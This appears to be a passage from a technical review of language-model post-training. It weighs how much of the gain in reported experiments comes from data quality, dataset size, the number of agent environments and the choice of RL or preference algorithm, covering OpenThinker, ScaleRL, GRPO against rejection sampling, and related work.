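Datasets with the same number of examples can also differ in how much training they provide. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples with an average reasoning trace of about 11,600 tokens and cut the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work. This left about 330 tokens per trace, so the student trained on about 35 times fewer tokens from the same number of examples. Its average score on four tests fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. Some of the gain from a filter that selects questions with long answers may therefore come from the extra training compute.

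### The OpenThinker models

The same project released a series of datasets and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on each. The table gives the models' scores on two mathematics contests, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench. The fourth row shows a trial run on part of the last dataset.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
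| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | About 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Trial run on OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 54.3 | 41.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

All of these models learned by SFT, but the rise from 14.3% to 69.0% on AIME 2024 can't be attributed to better data alone, because the datasets also grew about 70-fold. Larger datasets meant more training compute, since Guha and colleagues made five passes over any dataset well above about 3,000 examples. For datasets above 31,600 examples, they doubled the learning rate and quadrupled the batch size, which are settings that count as part of the algorithm.

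The trial run helps separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. It used slightly fewer examples than OpenThinker-7B and scored 25 points higher on AIME 2024. The newer examples had a different teacher, different question sources, stricter question selection and no answer verification. Increasing the dataset from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples of the same kind added another 14.7 points. By this comparison, the better recipe accounts for a little under two thirds of the rise from 29.3% to 69.0%, and the larger dataset accounts for the rest.

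On LiveCodeBench the proportions are reversed. The new recipe added 4.9 points at roughly equal dataset size, and the larger dataset added 20.8. The share of the series' progress that came from data quality therefore depends on the benchmark, even for one model and one training method.

These figures are rough. If the newer traces were longer, the trial run used more compute than OpenThinker-7B despite having fewer examples. Test conditions also affect scores. OpenThinker2-7B scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 in the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, not 60.7%. The split might also look different if the dataset had grown before the recipe improved.

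The fixed-size experiments fill only part of this gap, because they show which choices helped at 31,600 examples, and several of those choices matter mainly at other sizes. Collecting 16 answers per question did little at that size, but it helped make a dataset of 1.2 million possible. Strict selection of questions might also become less useful as a dataset grows, because a team eventually runs out of the best ones.

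### More environments or more training?

For agents, the equivalent of a new question source is a new environment, such as another software project to repair or another set of tools to use. In 2026, several groups built hundreds or thousands of environments and found that models trained on more of them did better. But adding environments usually adds tasks, and often training time, so the meaning of each result depends on what the experiment kept fixed.

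| Study | Training | What changed | Fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLI-Gym* | SFT | Number of software projects | 100 recorded solutions |
| *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* | RL | 20,000 synthetic problems added to 25,000 real ones | Overall training budget |
| *ToolVerse* | RL | 100 to 422 environments | None stated |
| *EnvFactory* | SFT, then RL | 50 to 85 environments | None stated |

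In *CLI-Gym*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) created training tasks by having an agent damage a working software installation until some of the software's tests failed. The task was then to repair the damage. They made 1,655 such tasks from 29 software projects and recorded strong models solving them. To study diversity, they always fine-tuned on exactly 100 recorded solutions but varied how many projects these came from. Scores rose steadily with the number of projects. Since the number of solutions stayed the same, this is good evidence that variety itself helped, though the solutions may still have differed in length or difficulty.

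Their other results suggest that training data closely matched to the test can be more effective than a much larger dataset that matches it less well. They tested on Terminal-Bench 1.0, a set of 80 Linux command-line tasks.

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.3 | 25.0 |
| 48,000 recorded solutions to general programming tasks | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| 291 recorded solutions to CLI-Gym tasks | 32.4 | 39.5 |
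| Both | 38.9 | 46.1 |

The 291 solutions raised the smaller model's score by 22.1 points, almost twice as much as the 48,000 did. The 291 taught the model to diagnose a broken system from the command line, which is much of what this test measures, so the result doesn't show that each one was hundreds of times better in general. Adding more solutions of the same kind also had limited value, because performance leveled off after about 200.

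Lin and colleagues selected the 291 solutions from 417 successful ones by removing those that were very short or involved cheating. When they trained Qwen3-32B on these data alone, it scored slightly higher with all 417 than with the 291 (33.8% against 32.4%). When they first trained it on the 48,000 general solutions, it scored higher with the 291 (38.9% against 36.4%). They conclude that data quality matters more once a model has basic agent skills. This is plausible, but on an 80-task test the two differences amount to about one and two tasks.

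The best-controlled RL result concerns programming problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-8B Base on either 25,000 or 81,000 real problems, with three random seeds. Performance leveled off early with both sets, and the larger set did not improve it in proportion to its size.

A teacher model then wrote a new problem from a piece of existing code and was told how often a weaker version of itself could solve it. The teacher made the problem harder if more than 65% of the attempts succeeded and easier if none did. Repeating this for six rounds produced a set of related problems at different levels of difficulty.

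Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 of these problems to the 25,000 real ones without increasing the training budget, so the model saw each problem less often. Coding performance improved faster and more stably in all three models, and mathematics performance improved in two of them. On most coding measures, the mixed set of 45,000 problems also gave better results than the 81,000 real ones. Because the budget was fixed, extra training can't explain the result, so the new problems must have been more useful than further repetition of the old ones.

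Another comparison used two synthetic sets of matched difficulty, one generated from solutions to the real problems and the other from random open-source code. The set generated from random code gave better coding results. This supports diversity as the explanation more directly than the OpenThoughts mixing experiment does, because adding variety there also meant adding weaker sources.

Evidence from tool use is less clear. For *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) built 422 small imitations of online services, with 4,438 tools in total. They trained Qwen3-8B with RL on different numbers of these environments and tested it on BFCL, which measures tool use over several turns, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

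| Training environments | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.88 | 27.87 |
| 100 | 35.00 | 27.33 |
| 200 | 35.75 | 27.57 |
| 300 | 36.00 | 32.12 |
| 422 | 37.50 | 32.37 |

On BFCL, the first 100 environments brought 6.1 of the 8.6 points gained, and the other 322 brought 2.5. On τ²-Bench, the first 200 environments did not raise the score, which then rose by 4.6 points with the next 100. Some of those 100 may have resembled the services in the test. A single lucky training run could also explain the jump.

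Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity of the environments, not to extra rollouts. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they don't say they kept the number of tasks constant. They created up to ten tasks for each environment, so the larger sets of environments probably contained more tasks. They could test their explanation by training on the same total number of tasks, drawn from 100 environments in one run and 422 in another.

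The same uncertainty affects *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained three Qwen3 models on 50, 75 and 85 tool environments. BFCL scores rose with each increase. The paper sees diminishing returns because scores rose more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were equally useful.

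A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of diminishing returns. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on only 250 example conversations raised its BFCL score from 33.5% to 41.3%, while the full set of 1,622 raised it to 44.3%. More than two thirds of the gain came from less than a sixth of the conversations. The experiment was designed to compare 250 ordinary conversations with 250 in which a model had rewritten the user's requests to be vaguer and more natural. Rewriting added between 0.4 and 1.0 points across three model sizes. All three gains are positive, but they are too small to be convincing without repeated training runs.

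The number of environments is a poor guide to their quality when different teams built them. Using SFT followed by RL with 85 environments, Xu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's overall average from 29.2% to 33.4%. A released model from another project with 191 environments scored 32.7%, and one from a project with 526 scored 28.7%, slightly below the original Qwen3-8B. A large collection therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain, but these results can't establish that the smaller collection was better, because the projects also trained their models differently.

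*Poseidon* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built the largest collection, turning 7,110 scientific software projects into 97,659 environments. It reached this number by making several kinds of task from one scientific analysis: reproducing all of it, carrying out one part, filling in missing code, or correcting a deliberate error. From the same 306 projects, its method produced 5,370 environments, while an earlier method produced 575. This comparison fixes the source projects but not the training budget, so it measures how efficiently the method produces data, not how much a model learns from each environment.

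Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on 64,477 successful solutions by a stronger model. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.9% on BioCoder, a biology programming test, and from 26.5% to 33.3% on ScienceAgentBench. They report that the wider range of software projects and the different kinds of task both contributed. These gains are much smaller than the 22 points that Lin and colleagues got from 291 solutions. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the number of examples alone is clearly a poor predictor of the size of the gain.

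### How far the results carry over

Nearly all of these experiments used Qwen models, most of them with 35 billion parameters or fewer. There is some evidence that good data help other models too. When Guha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 of their examples, its AIME 2024 score rose from 4.7% to 37.0%. But they didn't repeat their tests of individual data choices on Llama, so a different source or teacher might have been best for it. One reason to expect such differences is that verification had opposite effects on their 7- and 32-billion-parameter models.

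Many of the gains also depend on a stronger teacher. In the SFT experiments, better data usually meant better examples of what another model could already do, and the training budgets don't count the teacher's compute. A developer whose model is already the strongest available can't improve it this way. Guha and colleagues leave open what happens as a student approaches its teacher's level.

The value of a data improvement may also depend on the algorithm. In the OpenThoughts experiments, removing wrong answers hardly mattered. This makes sense for SFT, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of useful reasoning. In RL, a wrong grade can reverse the direction of the update for every token in an answer. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, OLMo 2 improved significantly only when the grading was correct. A team that judged answer checking by its effect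 on SFT could badly underestimate its value for RL.

Testing whether the effect of data depends on the algorithm would require varying the data under more than one algorithm. Zhou and colleagues came close when they trained Qwen3-8B on all 422 environments with both GRPO and their own algorithm, which assigns credit turn by turn. GRPO reached 35.25% on BFCL, about the same as the new algorithm reached with 100 environments. But they varied the number of environments only with the new algorithm, so their results don't show whether the other 322 environments helped GRPO as much as they helped the new algorithm.

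## How much changes when only the algorithm changes?

To isolate the algorithm, an experiment must change only the update and keep the prompts, grader and starting model the same. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments of this kind in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which they held back for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times, and its pass rate was the share of correct answers.

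### A curve instead of a score

Khatri and colleagues compare algorithms by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours. The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and the exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A better algorithm may have a higher ceiling or reach the same ceiling with less compute.

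Two of their runs differed only in batch size. With 768 rollouts per batch, the fitted values were $A=0.610$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$. With 2,048 they were $A=0.645$, $B=1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$. If both runs start from a pass rate of 35%, an assumed figure, the equation gives:

| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 48.7% |
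| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.8% |

The curves cross at about 34,000 GPU-hours. A team that stopped at 5,000 would find the larger batch 14 points worse, but a team that continued to 100,000 would find it almost 3 points better.

The compute multiplier changes just as much. The larger batch needs about 16,900 GPU-hours to reach 55% and the smaller one about 4,800, so switching to the larger batch has a multiplier of about 0.28 at that level. The larger batch needs about 44,000 GPU-hours to reach 62%, and the smaller one never reaches it. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens had a similar effect, with a later midpoint and a ceiling of 0.645.

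### What raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the reference model and changed one component at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two changes raised the fitted ceiling substantially.

One change was to compute the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch in token probabilities between the generation and training programs. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

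The other was the type of loss. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. Clipping drops tokens that have moved past the limit, while CISPO caps their weight and keeps them in the update. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. Both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO.

Most other choices mainly affected efficiency. Letting the generators work continuously and sending them new weights after every update reduced idle time, so the model approached its ceiling sooner. Three ways of scaling the advantage performed about equally well. With the batch size fixed, it made little difference whether the model wrote 8 or 32 answers to each prompt.

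Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. To check each choice, they returned one component at a time to its old setting and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Now all the ceilings fell within 0.02 of each other, about the variation they had found among three identical ScaleRL runs. Going back to the DAPO loss lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly moved the ceiling, and removing the 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

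The gain from better precision therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. The change added nine points to a fragile baseline but almost nothing to a recipe that other changes had already made stable. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its ceiling of 0.52 is extrapolated from a run that could not have continued much longer. Khatri and colleagues still recommend the precision fix, partly because it helped ScaleRL on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout.

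Tuning also explains part of the difference between losses. Changing the upper clipping limit changed the performance ceiling with the DAPO loss, while CISPO gave almost the same result over a wide range of limits. A well-tuned DAPO loss may therefore match CISPO, but a team is more likely to choose a limit that works well on the first try with CISPO.

Khatri and colleagues also rebuilt four published recipes and ran them on their own data: GRPO as DeepSeek used it, DAPO, and the recipes behind the models Magistral and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, 0.61. The GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit unfinished.

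### What a fitted ceiling leaves out

The equation holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, as Khatri and colleagues note, so the ceiling of 0.61 is not a general limit on what RL can do for an 8-billion-parameter model. Better prompts or a better grader could change all three fitted values, but these experiments don't show by how much. The test problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so a team that replaced the collection would also have to decide which test to use.

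Changing the model moved the ceiling more than most changes of algorithm did. Scout, trained with ScaleRL on the same problems, had a fitted ceiling of 0.71. Adding coding problems to the 8-billion-parameter model's training left its mathematics ceiling at 0.595, a change within the margin of error, but the coding problems were not meant to improve its mathematics.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that data can matter even when the algorithm stays the same. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run added 5,000 coding problems. They then counted how many problems in CodeContests, a programming test, each model could solve at least once in many attempts. Compared with the base model, this number rose in one run and fell in the other.

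*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) proposes that data and graders can move the ceiling, while loss design and precision more directly affect efficiency. The experiments that removed one component from ScaleRL fit this account, but those on the weaker baseline do not, because the changes to loss type and precision raised the ceiling most there.

The estimated ceiling also depends on which curve is fitted. A power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first half of their longest run predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. The sigmoid predicted 64.5%, and the run leveled off near 65%. This is good evidence for the sigmoid, but they had 50,000 GPU-hours of data to fit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably from runs that stop before they saturate, and for shorter runs it fits a straight line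 in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues tested how well both kinds of curve predict later training and found that reliability varied with the training mixture and the subject of the test. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the same sigmoid and treats the fitted ceiling as an extra measure, not a substitute for a long run. That seems the right way to treat the ceilings from the 4,000-hour experiments too. The curves from the 16,000-hour runs deserve more trust because Khatri and colleagues fitted each one to the first half of the run and checked it against the second.

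### Do the algorithms differ at all?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) suggests that the choice of loss hardly matters. Li implemented 51 algorithms in one program, compared eight of them on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, and tested 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The study's roughly 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total, less than 2% of the 16,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues used for a single run.

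All the models were trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table gives some of their scores on the GSM8K test. SimPO is a version of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
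| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |

Li concludes that no version of DPO significantly beat the original, and that the ranking of methods reverses at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO goes from worst to best. Li also concludes that the choice of loss function accounts for about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size and 10 for the type of training.

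The 1-point estimate is hard to reconcile with Li's own results. SimPO, which changes only the loss, scored 11.5 points below plain DPO in the test of 20 versions. Three versions of GRPO with different losses scored 58.0%, 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters. Even DPO and the similar methods IPO and KTO, which Li treats as a cluster, differed by 3.2 points.

The lack of a significant winner is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Each version of DPO had five runs, and plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Because Li made 19 comparisons, each had to pass a strict threshold ($p<0.0026$). The best version, ORPO, led by 4.1 points and did not pass ($p=0.013$). If a new version varied as much as DPO, even a true advantage of 6 points would pass only about half the time. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, but the runs varied too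 much for that to be true.

Some of the large losses may come from settings rather than algorithms. SimPO stops pushing hard on a pair of answers once the preferred one leads by a target margin. With Li's settings, $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the average log-probability per token has to differ by 5, so tokens in the preferred answer must be, on average, about 150 times as likely as those in the other answer. Hardly any pair could meet that target. Settings may also explain the 5.2% score for CISPO, the version of GRPO whose loss Khatri and colleagues liked best. They capped the ratio at 4 or more, while Li used limits of 0.8 and 1.2, which clipped 73% to 85% of the ratios.

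The results suggest that most small changes to DPO have effects too small for this study to detect, and that a bad combination of loss and settings can ruin a run.

Much of the reversal in ranking comes from answer format. Li's main scores count only answers in the expected format, but the paper also reports scores from a more flexible grader. The original 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with strict grading and 62.9% with flexible grading. SFT raised the strict score by about 7 points and lowered the flexible one by almost 19, so the model's formatting improved while its mathematics apparently got worse.

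At 7 billion parameters, flexible grading moves SimPO from first to fourth of the five methods, with a score of 81.0% compared with DPO's 85.0%. Part of the reversal remains, though, because SFT had the best score of the five at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion with either grader. That may reflect the data more than the algorithms, since SFT trained on the dataset's reference solutions while the preference methods used answers generated by the model itself. A stronger model may have less to learn from the reference solutions. Comparisons of GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, such as *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), have a related problem because the two methods train on different parts of the model's output.

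Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models differently from the smaller ones, using low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train small matrices added to them. As a check, Li tried adapters at 3 billion parameters and got scores within 1.6 points of full training, but those scores mostly measured format, so the check isn't very informative. A bug also fed the examples to the model in the same order whatever the random seed. Li fixed this for the reruns at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the repeated runs at 7 billion are identical, so each score there rests on effectively a single run. The study therefore doesn't establish which method wins at 7 billion parameters, though rankings may well change with size.

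Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by only 0.54 on MATH, a set of contest problems, where scores ran from 26.5% to 27.0%. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model trained on. That is true of these results, but none of the models trained on MATH, and a gap of 0.54 points on 5,000 problems is within sampling error. On three general tests, the trained models stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's average. If training barely changes a score, the choice of training algorithm can't change it much either. Li would have to train the models on contest problems to find out whether algorithms matter for contest mathematics.

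### GRPO against REINFORCE++

In one comparison on agents, the choice of algorithm had a larger effect than the size of the model. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models with both GRPO and REINFORCE++, neither of which uses a value model. The environments were the same for both algorithms: TextCraft, a text-based crafting game; BabyAI, in which the agent follows written instructions in a grid world; and a set of questions that require a search engine.

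| Model | RL algorithm | TextCraft | BabyAI | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 14.0 | 52.2 | 13.5 |
| 3B | REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 70.0 | 13.3 |
| 3B | GRPO | 75.0 | 93.3 | 25.8 |
| 7B | None | 42.0 | 66.7 | 18.8 |
| 7B | REINFORCE++ | 73.0 | 84.4 | 24.0 |
| 7B | GRPO | 83.0 | 92.2 | 34.0 |

The smaller model trained with GRPO beat the larger one trained with REINFORCE++ on all three tasks. Switching the smaller model from REINFORCE++ to GRPO added 47 points on TextCraft, while keeping REINFORCE++ and switching to the larger model added 45. On BabyAI the gains were 23 and 14 points, and on search about 13 and 11.

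GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE++ likely comes from the baseline each algorithm uses to judge an attempt. GRPO compares an attempt with others at the same task. REINFORCE++ normalizes scores over a batch that mixes many tasks, so failing a nearly impossible task can count against the model as heavily as failing an easy one. Xi and colleagues also attribute GRPO's advantage to a steadier learning signal, although they describe its baseline as learned, when it is the group's average score.

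These results contradict any general rule that changing the algorithm changes scores by a few points at most. They are weaker evidence of how much better GRPO is. Xi and colleagues report one score for each combination, with no repeated training runs. On search, the small model was no better after training with REINFORCE++ than before, so that run may have failed for reasons that tuning could fix. GRPO's lead on TextCraft also fell from 47 points with the smaller model to 10 with the larger one, which was already much better at the game before training.

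Another change to the algorithm in the same paper had a smaller effect. Xi and colleagues began training with a low limit on the agent's number of turns and raised it in stages, instead of keeping it fixed. With the environments unchanged, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 2 to 6.5 points across five kinds of task.

### PPO, GRPO and DAPO

Direct comparisons of PPO with its best-known descendants mostly find small differences. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with all three on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Lian then tested the models on other tasks:

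| Test | Before RL | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam. DAPO did best or tied for best on every test, but it led GRPO by at most 2.5 points. Lian's best version of DAPO left out dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose answers all receive the same score. Turning on dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy and added about 25% to the time per step.

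Settings within one algorithm could matter as much as the choice between algorithms. Lian found that GRPO worked best with a moderate penalty for drifting from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.0075 or 0.01. A coefficient of 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath* for a larger model, made accuracy much worse. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to four helped, but going from four to eight added little. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, many of these algorithms can be tuned to fit a specific task, so a comparison with fixed settings partly measures which algorithm's settings suit the task.

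PPO and GRPO were even closer in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). After 250 steps on Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO reached a reward of 0.567 and GRPO 0.575. A gap that small could easily be seed noise. *GVPO++* (2026) reports that its method beat GRPO on mathematics tests. When it repeated that comparison with ten seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.2 points, depending on the measure.

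Papers that introduce a new algorithm tend to report clearer wins. In the earlier work that Khatri and colleagues describe, DAPO beat GRPO, and VAPO, a version of PPO with a better-trained value model, then beat both. LitePPO, a simple combination of existing techniques, also beat GRPO and DAPO, on smaller models and with less compute. These results can't be used to rank the algorithms, because the teams used different models and budgets and had the most reason to tune their own method. They do suggest that dropping the value model isn't what makes an algorithm good, since methods with and without one have won.

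*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader comparison. By Li's count, it covers 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but at a single model size, so it can't show whether the algorithms' ranking changes as models grow.

### Why a short run can mislead

Khatri and colleagues exclude roughly the first 1,000 steps from their fits, because the pass rate rises quickly at first and only later settles into a predictable curve. The 250-step comparison of PPO and GRPO and Lian's runs of about 520 steps both ended well before that point. Steps are not equivalent across models and datasets, but results from so early in training may be a poor guide to each algorithm's final performance.

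A small early gain can grow because the better algorithm stays stable for longer. Khatri and colleagues found that, at their usual batch size, training tended to break down when 10% to 15% of answers hit the length limit. A change that prevents this may appear to have no benefit for the first few thousand GPU-hours but later be necessary for the run to continue.

A setting that does better early in training can also do worse later. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent to answer search questions, a limit of 10 turns gave higher rewards at first than a limit of 5. The 10-turn run then collapsed while the 5-turn run kept improving until it leveled off, so anyone comparing them early would have picked the wrong setting.

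If two algorithms share a ceiling, the faster one's lead in benchmark points shrinks toward zero as training continues, even though it still saves compute. For example, one algorithm might follow the curve for the batch of 768, again starting from 35%, while a slower one follows an otherwise identical curve whose midpoint comes at twice the compute. The faster algorithm leads by about 8 points after 3,600 GPU-hours and by about 0.2 after 50,000. The slower one needs exactly twice as much compute to reach any given score, so the compute multiplier is 2 throughout.

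## What if the algorithm works by choosing its own data?

Two algorithms given the same prompts can learn from different ones. In RL, the update rule partly determines which prompts affect the model and how strongly, and the model generates the answers it trains on. Part of an algorithm's measured advantage may therefore come from selecting better training material. A team could perhaps select that material in advance and train on it with a simpler algorithm.

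### GRPO's built-in filter

GRPO computes each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average, so if all $G$ answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes no gradient, except through any penalty for drifting from the reference model.

If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

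$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For a group of eight rollouts, this gives:

| Success rate | All eight wrong | All eight right | Mixed, so the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66.3% | About 0% | 33.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.95 | About 0% | 66.3% | 33.7% |

If a team has 300 prompts, 100 at each success rate, one pass through them produces about 167 mixed groups on average. About 99 of these come from the prompts with a success rate of 0.5, so a third of the prompts supply about 60% of the groups the model learns from.

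Hard and easy prompts also affect training differently when they produce a mixed group. At a success rate of 0.05, a mixed group usually has one right answer with an advantage of 2.65 and seven wrong ones at −0.38, so the update mainly makes a rare success more likely. At 0.95, it usually has one wrong answer at −2.65 and seven right ones at 0.38, so the update mainly makes a rare mistake less likely.

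The filter depends on the group size, which is a setting of the algorithm. For a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, increasing the group from eight rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 34% to 96%. The list of prompts stays the same, but many more of the hard ones affect the model. The filter also changes during training, as the model masters some prompts and begins to solve others.

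Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps every correct answer, so it gives easier prompts more weight. If it sampled 192 answers to each of three prompts with the success rates above, it would keep about 10, 96 and 182. The easiest prompt would supply 63% of the training examples and the hardest 3%.

### GRPO against rejection sampling on the same prompts

If GRPO's advantage comes from its filter, rejection sampling should catch up when it is trained on filtered prompts. Lakshya Chaudhry tested this prediction in *Is it RL or Data?*, using counting puzzles from *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026). A simple one is to take the integers from 1 to 100, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 3, and count what remains. Bauer and colleagues had found that GRPO was up to five times as sample-efficient with prompts of mixed difficulty as with easy prompts, but they hadn't tried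 another training method.

Chaudhry had the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, attempt each puzzle eight times. Puzzles with at least six correct attempts counted as easy, those with two to five as medium, and the rest as hard. This gave three sets of prompts:

- *Easy:* 100 easy puzzles.
- *Mixed:* 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard puzzles.
- *Curated:* the 73 puzzles from the mixed set that the base model solved at least once but not every time.

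The curated set applies GRPO's filter in advance. Chaudhry trained models on each set with both methods, using three seeds for each of the six combinations. For rejection sampling, the base model wrote 192 answers per prompt, and training used the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps with eight prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 19,200 rollouts on each set. Rejection sampling also had 19,200 rollouts on the easy and mixed sets, but it had 14,016 on the curated set.

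Before any training, Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, the predictions and the results that would refute them. A difference counted as an effect only if it was more than twice the standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign on a harder test. Rejection sampling got 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used a single recipe based on the one from Bauer and colleagues, so if GRPO did better, poor tuning of rejection sampling would be an unlikely reason.

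The table gives average accuracy on 300 test puzzles. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO | GRPO's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

GRPO did better on all three sets. Chaudhry originally planned only the curated comparison and added the other two after seeing the test results. The added comparisons are still useful because they show a similar lead when both methods have the same number of rollouts. A control run of GRPO with random rewards scored only 47.7%, so the gain depended on correct grading.

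Chaudhry had predicted that curated prompts would close most of the gap between rejection sampling and GRPO. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with curated prompts than with the mixed set. The drop is weak evidence of harm, since testing the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, but there was no sign of the predicted benefit. Curation made no detectable difference to GRPO either, as one would expect if GRPO already filters its own prompts.

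However, this was a weak test of the filtering explanation. Curation removed seven easy puzzles and 20 hard ones, but rejection sampling had barely used the hard ones anyway, drawing only 595 of its 7,961 training examples from all 34 hard puzzles in the mixed set. The curated set also stayed fixed, while GRPO's filter changed as the model did. On the mixed prompts, the share of groups that gave no training signal rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end. The experiment is therefore evidence against a fixed filter as the explanation, but is less informative about one that adapts.

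Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed set came from hard test puzzles, where its accuracy reached 58.0%, compared with 29.0% for the base model. Rejection sampling scored between 23.3% and 29.7% on these puzzles, whichever prompts it used. Limiting the number of answers kept per prompt would give hard puzzles more weight and might narrow the gap, but Chaudhry did not try this.

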